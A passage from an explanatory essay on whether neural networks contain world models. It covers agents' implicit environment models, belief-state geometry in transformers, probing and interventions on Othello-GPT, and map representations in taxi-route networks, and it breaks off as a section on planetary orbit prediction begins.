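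The proof shows how to recover the agent's information about its environment from the goals it chooses. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent has to push it ten times, and chooses whether to aim for at most six openings or more than six. Its first action shows its choice. "More than six" is better, with a probability of 0.65. If the dividing line moves to seven, "at most seven" is better, with a probability of 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches to the "at most" goal when the line reaches seven, and an observer can work out from this that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range.

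The theorem doesn't cover agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if every goal has to come true immediately after the first action, even an optimal agent's choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. To open the door in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how often it works. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a network that only predicts text, because the network isn't pursuing goals.

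The assumptions are demanding, but the method can work without all of them. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Choosing at random makes the estimates less accurate but doesn't remove the need to learn about the environment.

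One objection is that the assumption contains much of the conclusion. An agent that can always choose correctly between "at most six" and "more than six" must be sensitive to how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues see it as a strength that the proof needs only *n* goals of this kind, but giving an agent these goals is close to asking it for the probabilities directly.

Another objection is that an enormous lookup table, listing the best action for every goal and every history, could satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover the probabilities from it, just as an astronomer could work out the period of Mars from an almanac, but nothing in the table would work like the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. So the theorem limits how ignorant a capable agent can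 be, but Brooks could accept it and still deny that his robots contain explicit representations.

The recovered model may also leave out what causes what. If a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading change in the same step, the probabilities will usually fit whether the temperature changes the reading or the reading changes the temperature. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

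### What an optimal predictor has to remember

The field of *computational mechanics* studies what a system has to store about the past to predict the future as well as possible. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield links the field to Conant and Ashby's work. The main idea of computational mechanics is to group pasts together if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Each group is a predictive state, usually called a *causal state*, as in *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025). That name can be misleading because, according to *Causal Blankets* (2020), these states are guaranteed to support conclusions about what would have happened if things had been different only when the system is fully observed.

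A standard example is the *even process*, a random string of zeros and ones in which ones occur only in blocks of even length. A machine with two states, A and B, can generate it. In A, the machine writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0 it stays in A, and after a 1 it moves to B, where it always writes another 1 and returns to A. It can produce 0110111100 but never 01110.

Someone who sees only the symbols needs to know whether the number of ones since the last zero is even or odd. If it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. The strings 0 and 011110011 therefore leave the observer in the same predictive state, while 01 leaves the observer in a different one. The observer needs exactly two such states.

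A table based on the last ten symbols would do worse, even with 1,024 rows. About one time in 32, all ten symbols are ones, and the table can't show whether the block of ones began an odd or an even number of symbols ago. A longer table makes this problem rarer, but a single switch that flips at every one and resets at every zero eliminates it.

Before the first zero, an observer can't be sure which state the machine is in. The probabilities the observer assigns to the states are called a *belief state*. The machine spends two thirds of its time in A, so the observer starts with 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the first symbol is a 1, the machine was either in A and moved to B, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or in B and moved to A, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The two cases are equally likely, so A and B now each have probability 1/2.

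| Symbols so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that predictive states are the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction, and that no other summary of that size does as well. Any other optimal predictor must make at least the same distinctions, but it may make useless ones too. For example, a table with a separate row for every past makes every possible distinction. An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish pasts that lead to different futures, but it has to merge the others only if it must also be as small as possible. Conant and Ashby's theorem likewise applies only to the simplest optimal regulators.

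### Belief states in transformers

A network has a limited number of weights, so it is under some pressure to economise. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether training produces belief states in *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one on strings built from three symbols, generated by a process with three hidden states. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. An ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle.

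The researchers fitted a linear function from the network's 64 final activations to these beliefs, and the pattern appeared. It had emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the function sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern didn't come from the fitting method. The network had received only the symbols, never the hidden states.

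Another process produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An ideal observer has 36 possible beliefs about it. Many of these give the same probabilities for the next digit and differ only in what they predict for later digits. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). This suggests that training a network only to predict the next symbol can make it store information that is useful for later predictions.

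But optimal prediction doesn't require a network to store its beliefs in a particular way. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights a researcher set by hand. It solves the same task perfectly, but a linear function cannot recover the beliefs from its activations. So the linear pattern shows what gradient descent tends to produce. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether their networks used the beliefs.

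*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. It also explains how a transformer builds the geometry through *attention*, which brings in information from earlier symbols. These experiments use small, artificial processes. For example, *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses strings of ten symbols from a three-symbol alphabet. There are only 59,049 such strings, so a table of all of them would be easy to store.

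In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. Without further training, the models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the activations, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Memorisation is not a plausible explanation for these results, because the researchers designed 30 of the processes for the study.

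Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations for the last ten letters to match a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards the correct ones for the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not bring them closer to that target. Later processing therefore depends on this part of the activations. But a belief also fixes the probabilities for the next letter, so changing the belief partly means changing those probabilities. The researchers could alter beliefs without altering those probabilities, but could not establish whether this affected predictions further ahead.

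The models' activations also contained more information than their final outputs reflected. The outputs of Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues examined most closely, were typically about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

Belief states are harder to find when nobody knows the process that produced the data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of features can form a triangle just by covering different parts of some variable, without representing a mixture of possibilities. Only one group in the study passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

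### One sequence, two machines

Even a perfect predictor with no more belief states than it needs may not work like the process it predicts. For example, a different machine can also generate the even process. After each zero, it picks at random how many pairs of ones to write next: none with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. It writes those pairs, then a zero, and picks again. Every string is as likely from this machine as from the machine with states A and B, so no amount of data could show which machine produced it.

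The machines behave differently when someone interferes with them. Suppose each machine's random part jams in the middle of a long block, so that it can only give the result that leads to a zero. The machine with states A and B finishes the current pair of ones and then writes zeros. The other machine writes all the ones it has already chosen before writing zeros.

Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same observations, and that predicting data often requires a larger mechanism than generating it. For example, an ideal observer of their three-state process needs far more than three belief states. The predictor has its own structure, which comes from the statistics of the observations and the need to infer what is hidden.

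This gives a stronger predictive criterion, under which a system must predict the whole future as well as possible and keep only the distinctions it needs to do so. It rules out the ten-symbol table, which predicts too badly, and the table of all pasts, which stores too much. But a system can meet this criterion without meeting Craik's definition on the demanding reading, which requires the parts of a model to depend on one another as the causes in the process do. The predictor with one switch matches the machine with states A and B, because its two positions correspond to A and B and change when they do. It doesn't match the other machine, which has to keep track of how many ones are left. Whether the predictor works like its source therefore depends on something about the source that the predictor can't detect.

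A system can also meet the stronger criterion without having a model on the lenient reading, which only requires a model to combine its ingredients in the same form as the process. The single large wheel cut to follow next year's tides at Liverpool has a different position for every moment of the year, so it keeps apart all the moments that lead to different futures, but it doesn't combine a lunar wave with a solar one. Similarly, a network may predict orbits accurately without containing the law of force that produces them.

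Richer data can narrow this gap. If someone repeatedly jammed the random part while recording the strings, and marked each time, the two machines would produce different records. An optimal predictor of the second machine would then have to account for the ones still to come after a jam, which a single switch cannot do.

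## Does a network trained on game moves contain a model of the board?

Board games suit this question because their rules are completely known. A short program can work out the true position after any sequence of moves, and researchers can compare that position with the activations of a network that has received only the moves. They first have to decide what counts as finding the position in the activations, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a definition for this purpose.

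### A definition that experiments can test

They illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, *W*, is a real living room. A camera turns the room into input data, *X*. A network computes activations, *Z*, from *X* and uses them to produce instructions for the motors. The possible world model, *M*, is much simpler than the room and might be just the robot's position on a floor plan.

There are two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark the robot's position, which gives a function *φ*. Alternatively, the camera (*α*) and the first part of the network (*f*) can turn the room into activations, and a probe (*g*) can read a position from them. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same answer for every state *w* of the room, at least approximately:

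*φ*(*w*) = *g*(*f*(*α*(*w*)))

Both *φ* and *g* have to be simple, since a complicated probe could work out the position by itself. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell reports a related point that Andreas makes about his scale of models. Anyone who attributes a world model to a network should say which questions the model helps to answer and how much work it leaves to the user. If a simple probe can recover the position, little work is left.

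Trivial cases still satisfy the equation, so the definition adds three conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. The ball's speed in the two-weight network fails this condition because the input already gives the speed.

A series of measurements can contain a system's full state even when each measurement records only part of it. Suppose a weight bobs on a spring and a network receives only its height at regular intervals. The weight's state consists of two numbers, its height and its speed. Floris Takens published a theorem in 1980 showing that if a system's state has *n* dimensions, 2*n* + 1 consecutive observations of a single quantity normally contain a complete, though smoothly distorted, copy of the system. Five heights are therefore enough for the weight. If the weight's full motion can be found in the network's activations,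 it may be there only because the input already contained it. The same problem arises for language models, because word statistics already contain some geography.

The input and the activations may differ greatly in size, so it is hard to say when a function of one is as simple as a function of the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a control adapted from work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The researcher replaces the first part of the network with a random function and trains a new probe on the result. If the new probe fails where the original succeeded, the network's training probably contributed to the original's success.

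The second condition is that the world model is *emergent*, meaning that it isn't a simple function of the output either. A network trained to judge whether reviews are positive has to represent whether they are positive, since that is the answer to the task, so this representation isn't emergent.

Finally, a world model should be *causal*, meaning that the network's output depends on it. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They tested whether it was causal by fixing its value, which made the network write positive or negative text depending on the value they chose. The neuron affects the output, but it is an incomplete model of what the network needs because it doesn't determine the next character.

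This definition leaves out the effects of actions, so meeting it shows that a network represents where the robot is, but not what would happen if the robot turned left. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare it to Andreas's "map-type" model, which is one step above a lookup table and one below an orrery. Craik's models also have to run, but the equation in this definition compares the world with the activations at a single moment, whereas the equation for the clock face compared one moment with the next.

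### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre. If Black opens at C5, the disc at D5 turns black, and White has three legal replies.

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
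|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | | legal | black | legal |
| D | | black | black | |
| E | | white | black | legal |

A white disc at C4, for example, would trap the black disc at D4, because there is another white disc at E4. The written record of the game contains only "C5". It doesn't show that D5 changed colour, and a disc may change colour many times before the game ends.

In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess moves. The models mostly predicted legal moves and seemed to track the board, but the researchers did not examine how. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the internal workings of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves. It had eight layers, or stages of processing, and 512 activations for each move at each layer. Its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written in a vocabulary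 of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers gave the network no information that the tokens stood for squares or that there was a board.

The move that the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. For a second network, trained on about 140,000 games between people, the figure was 5.17 per cent. To test whether the first network's success came from memorising games, the researchers trained another one without any games that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. It can't have memorised the games that were left out, although its training data may have included some of the same positions, reached through other openings.

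Next, the researchers trained a probe for each square to read whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the trained network's best layer, but about 25 per cent on an untrained network. This comparison is the kind of control recommended in the later definition.

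A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so whether it is occupied is a linear function of the moves. By the definition, then, this part of the board isn't learned. The colour of a disc isn't a linear function of the moves, because it depends on which discs later moves trapped. The output doesn't usually reveal the colours either, since a list of legal moves shows that certain squares are empty but often doesn't determine who owns a disc in a crowded corner.

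### Mine and yours

The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. After the opening at C5, White is about to move, so E4 is "mine" and the other discs are "yours". On Black's next turn, the black discs are "mine" and the white discs are "yours". With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

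A network can represent who owns each disc linearly while a linear probe for colour fails. Let *s* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *s* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. No weighted sum of *s* and *t* can separate the two black cases from the two white ones.

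Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that predicts gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation, but Newton's law uses the square, so the square may be the more natural quantity for the network to represent. A probe's failure to find the quantity a researcher expected is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a model.

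### Changing the board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board by altering its activations until the probes classified one disc as the other player's. For example, if D5 became white again after Black opened with C5, White would lose the move C6 and gain B5, D3 and F5. No legal game reaches this position, because Black's first move always changes the colour of a disc.

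The researchers tried 1,000 alterations that gave reachable boards and 1,000 that gave unreachable ones. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. Nanda and colleagues reversed a disc's owner by adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations at each layer, and got a similar average of 0.10 errors.

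The unreachable boards are particularly good evidence because a store of past positions would not include them, yet the network's moves still changed as the rules require. The network also chose moves that were illegal in the actual game because they were legal on the false board. This meets the condition that a network can misrepresent its object and make mistakes as a result.

This is strong evidence that the network meets Craik's criterion for one aspect of the game, how a position determines the legal moves. The part of the activations that represents D5 affects whether the network predicts moves at C6 and B5, just as the disc at D5 affects whether those moves are legal. In another test, Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered one square at a time and measured how much a predicted move's probability fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always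 those that made the move legal. For the network trained on games between people, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had also learned something about good play.

### What separate probes leave out

Sixty-four successful probes can identify what is on each square, but a board also has relations between squares. D5 lies between C5 and E5, for example, and Othello's rules depend on such relations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that linear probes can recover the board without representing squares and colours as distinct concepts.

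Some evidence suggests that the network represents where squares are relative to one another. Li, Hopkins and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes and joined the points for neighbouring squares. For the trained network, the points formed a shape somewhat like the board's grid. However, the untrained network produced a jumbled version of the grid, so training can't be responsible for all of the resemblance.

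Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network organises its information as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and tried to map the activations of one onto those of another. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching positions without any paired examples, and high similarity between the networks' learned features, so these features are unlikely to be an accident of one network's training. But all the networks learned from the same kinds of game, so the features they share might reflect the statistics of the moves and not the board. The intervention results are more direct evidence of what the features represent.

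### One rule or many?

Othello-GPT has to combine information about many moves at once to work out the position on the board. A person could set up a board and replay the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues note that the network would need about 60 layers to do this, one for each move in the longest game, and it has eight.

Parts of the network's method are fairly clear. In the first layer, the mechanisms that bring in information from earlier moves mark which squares someone has played on. A probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. The network also represents which discs the latest move turned over. When Nanda and colleagues removed this information for one disc, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not changed colour. The average number of errors, measured against those moves, fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

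But the network doesn't always need the board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often towards the end of the game. This remained true when they checked only the squares that made each move legal. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts late in the game, when most empty squares are surrounded and a larger share of them are legal moves. Even so, altering the network's representation of the board late in the game changed its moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an intervention. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

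In 2024, researchers found evidence that the network uses many separate rules even to work out the state of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that applies one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule makes sense because a move at the edge often traps the discs next to it, but it can be wrong if the move traps discs only along the edge. The discs at B4 and C4 then keep their owner, and other neurons have to correct the mistake. The 2024 researchers' best guess was that the network had learned a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact method.

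Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they built a short tree of yes-or-no questions about the board and tested how well it predicted the neuron's activity. In the sixth layer, these trees fitted 913 of 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one particular pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do much of what their rules describe, but most of the probabilities did not fall that far, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next without following rules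 of this kind.

Having many separate rules doesn't by itself show that the network lacks a model. An ordinary program finds legal moves by applying one instruction to every square in every direction, one at a time. A machine that did all these checks at once would contain hundreds of separate parts, each dealing with a small piece of the board. An orrery is a model of the solar system even though it has separate gears for each planet and none of them contains a general law of motion.

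It matters more that some of the network's rules are only usually right. Unlike these rules, an orrery's gears don't cancel one another's mistakes, and Othello's rule for trapping discs has no exceptions. Still, Othello-GPT has a consistent picture behind its answers for at least much of the game, whereas the system that Quanta Magazine called a bag of heuristics has none. Many imperfect rules produce this picture, and later rules depend on it. The 2024 finding is compatible with the interventions because it is mainly about how the network works out the board, while they are about how the network uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly describe the network as having a world model but also using brittle heuristics.

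### Are the rules represented as well as the positions?

The rules of Othello never change during training, so the network can build them into its weights without representing them in its activations. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games with different rules. In one variant, legal moves trap discs as usual, but only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour, so if a move traps three in a row, the middle one keeps its colour. The same list of moves can be legal in both this variant and standard Othello but lead to different positions.

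The networks used largely the same representation of the board for both games. Vectors that Chawla and colleagues obtained from ordinary Othello could alter that representation in the variant almost as well as vectors obtained from the variant itself. The researchers also found a small circuit in the middle layers that responds to squares where the two games differ and affects which game the predictions follow. Before the moves revealed which game was being played, the network gave ordinary Othello 48 per cent of the probability it assigned to moves legal in only one game. The researchers could raise this share to 68 per cent or reduce it to 1 per cent by adjusting the circuit.

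This is some evidence of the ability that Johnson-Laird's listener needs when a description fits two layouts. After an ambiguous opening, probes could recover the position under either set of rules, although they became less accurate for the variant as the game went on. But the network doesn't always keep both possibilities. In another variant, trapped discs disappear and a player can move next to any of their own discs. These rules allow so many more games that a long random sequence of moves from the variant is almost never legal in ordinary Othello too. When a long sequence was legal in both games, probes recovered the ordinary position with about 99 per cent accuracy and the variant's with only 67 per cent. The network in effect treated these sequences as ordinary Othello, as an ideal predictor would, even though the variant was still possible.

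In a third variant, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules the same but scrambled the names of the squares. When they gave the network ordinary moves and applied a single rotation to its activations partway through, it predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly. The network had therefore learned a structure that doesn't depend on what the squares are called.

These experiments show that a network can represent which rules apply, and that its weights can compute the different positions that two sets of rules produce. They don't show that it contains either set of rules in a general form. If the network handles captures square by square, as the neuron for A4 suggests, it might have learned the rule well in some parts of the board and badly in others. Its low error rate makes large gaps unlikely for random games, but is weaker evidence about unusual positions.

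According to Chawla and colleagues, Karvonen found similar representations of the board in chess-playing models in 2024. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a different kind of network that receives the board itself as input. Finding the current position in its activations therefore wouldn't show that it had learned a world model. But they report that it also represents the best moves for later turns, which the input doesn't include.

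On the demanding reading, Craik's definition also requires changes in the network's board to work like changes in the game. In Othello, each move turns the current position into the next one. Othello-GPT largely recomputes each position from the list of moves. Its representation of newly flipped discs and the circuits that Maar described may do part of the game's updating, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the network uses its current board.

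Yuan and Søgaard tested their networks on predicting two moves in a row as well as one. With the full set of random games, error rates were below 0.1 per cent for one move but between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent for two. This may mean that the networks are worse at working out how a move will change the board than at representing the current board. This is uncertain, because a network that receives its own first move as input only has to make another one-move prediction.

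## What do a network's errors on street routes and planetary orbits show?

Othello-GPT makes almost no illegal moves, so the researchers who studied it were explaining a success. Some other networks do equally well on ordinary tests but fail when the task changes slightly. The best-known arguments that such failures show a network never had a model concern networks that learned taxi routes and planetary orbits. We reason the same way when we infer that a child who can recite the seven times table but can't work out 7 × 13 has only memorised it. Researchers have since looked inside one of the taxi networks, and their findings weaken this inference.

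### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using records of real taxi rides. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each leading from one intersection to the next in one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence listed the starting intersection, the destination, the turns ("N", "NE", "E" and so on) and finally a marker for arrival. It never named the intersections in between, so a network could track the taxi's position only by inferring it from the turns.

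The researchers made three sets of routes: the shortest route for each ride, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks that reach the destination indirectly. The three networks, each trained on one set, all gave valid routes for at least 96 per cent of new pairs of places, and the one trained on the unaltered shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The turn that each network rated most probable was almost always legal. Linear probes correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

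Vafa and colleagues considered this weak evidence of a map, because legal moves can be easy to find. They imagined a game like Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Two positions may differ only in which moves are legal many turns later, so a test has to cover more than the next move.

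They therefore compared pairs of routes that reached the same corner and had the same destination. A network that tracks the taxi's location should accept the same continuations after both. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. They also took routes to different corners and checked whether the network accepted continuations at the corner where they were legal and rejected them at the other. Finally, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

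| Training routes | Same corner treated alike | Different corners told apart | Valid routes when 1% of turns are detours | Valid routes when 75% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 66% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They fixed the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when no real one fitted the network's turns. Even the random-walk network's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and changed turns at random as often as the network made errors. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the number of errors alone couldn't explain why the network's map was so distorted.

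Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". Othello-GPT did well on their tests when it was trained on random games, but not when it was trained on championship games.

### Inside the random-walk network

The drawn map came from the network's output, and a traveller with a perfect map can still produce a nonsensical route by losing track of where they are on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network to find out whether the network's errors arose in this way.

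For each intersection, the researchers computed a vector by averaging the network's activations over many rides that passed through it and subtracting the average for all intersections. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested whether the network uses these vectors by replacing the vector for the taxi's intersection with the vector for another. For example, if the taxi was one block west of its destination and so should go east, they subtracted the vector for that intersection and added the one for the intersection a block south of the destination, from which the taxi should go north. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time. It never chose that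 turn without the change, and chose it only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections.

A map must show how intersections connect, so Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network represented the streets between them. They inserted the vector for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets. They also trained a probe for each compass direction to read where the taxi would end up if it turned that way, even if it didn't. These probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal turns at intersections left out of their training.

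The first of these results comes close to satisfying the equation for the clock face, since on most streets the network steps from one intersection to the next as the taxi does. The network also seems to store its current position and update it with each move. When the researchers erased information about earlier positions from rides of about 30 moves, they could recover the current position only 14.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent before. Erasing the earlier turns instead made almost no difference. In this respect the network works more like a taxi ride than Othello-GPT works like a game of Othello, since Othello-GPT largely recomputes the board from the list of moves.

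The evidence about streets is weaker than that about intersections. Beckmann and colleagues repeated their measurements on two smaller networks that were trained on random walks and coped better with detours than the large one. Probes could still recover where most streets led. But when they inserted an intersection and a turn, the correct next intersection was among the top five for only 39.7 per cent of streets in one network and 17.5 per cent in the other, compared with 93.3 per cent in the large one. The smaller networks may connect intersections in a way that this test misses, but so far a strong causal link from one intersection to the next has been found only in the large network.

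To reach a destination, the taxi has to follow the streets and also head in the right direction. The network has a separate mechanism for direction, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. It is a circular pattern in the activations whose angle matches the direction of the destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When the researchers turned the pattern, the taxi headed in the corresponding direction. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23 per cent of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94 per cent.

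### How a good map produces bad routes

The routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were much longer than the training rides, typically starting 32 moves from the destination rather than 9. The training rides therefore included hardly any positions where a taxi had already made 60 moves and still had 20 or more to go. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of those in the test, but 57 per cent of the failures happened there.

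Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the network stores intersections. Most of the variation among its 4,516 intersection vectors lies in 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and activity that represents one intersection partly activates others. This does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong. Late in a long ride, the signal weakens and the interference grows. The vector for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the network predicts a turn that would be legal at that wrong intersection.

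The researchers could produce this mistake deliberately. When they pushed the network's activations towards a particular wrong intersection, up to 48 per cent of its turns became illegal, and all of those turns would have been legal at the intersection they had chosen. Someone who reads a map correctly but is wrong about where they are makes the same kind of mistake. These errors support the claim that the network has a map, because a misrepresented position explains them.

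In only about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest vector belonged to a wrong intersection similar to the right one. In nearly as many, the right intersection's vector was still the strongest, but weaker ones promoted an illegal turn. In 29 per cent, the position signal had broken down so far that the strongest rival had little in common with the true intersection. Most of the rest came with a signal to abandon the route. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of error.

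A network can fail the test with two routes to one corner even when it recognises the corner. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the network represented the correct shared corner at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. A pair passes only if the network gives every move in 30 continuations a probability above 1 per cent. With distant destinations, a continuation typically had about 85 moves, so more than 2,500 probabilities had to exceed that threshold. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved only the destination, the score fell from 98 per cent for the nearest destinations to 17 per cent for the farthest.

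Their explanation may also account for the tangled map. Errors in the 2024 study's control were spread evenly, while the network's errors cluster in long rides, and one can lead to another once the network loses the position. This is still a guess, because nobody has redrawn the map from correct routes with clustered errors.

Losing track of position doesn't explain all the errors either. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's vector after every move, which in effect gave the network its position. The share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but success with detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed.

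### The other two taxi networks

These results do not extend to the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could locate the taxi at 99.6 per cent of intersections in the random-walk network, but by the same measure at only 12.7 per cent in the network trained on the shortest routes and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on altered lengths. Teleporting rarely worked in these two networks, and probes found the next intersection for less than a quarter of legal turns. Both networks did have a working goal compass, and they may plan good routes by combining it with patterns learned from millions of similar trips. That would explain why a single detour so often ruins their routes.

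The difference probably comes from the routes. A random walk reaches a corner from every side and leaves it in every direction, whereas shortest routes use the same few approaches repeatedly. However, the linear probes in the 2024 study identified the current intersection correctly 91 and 92 per cent of the time in these two networks, while comparing activations with averages identifies it about 20 per cent of the time. The networks may hold the taxi's position in a form that averaging misses. If so, their maps could be better than the later figures imply, though nobody has shown that the networks use these maps.

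So Vafa and colleagues were wrong about the random-walk network, whose map they printed, and may well be right about the other two. All three networks had failed the same tests, so the failures alone didn't show which had learned the streets.

### Orbits without a law of force

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these paths by a force between the Sun and each planet, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this force law.

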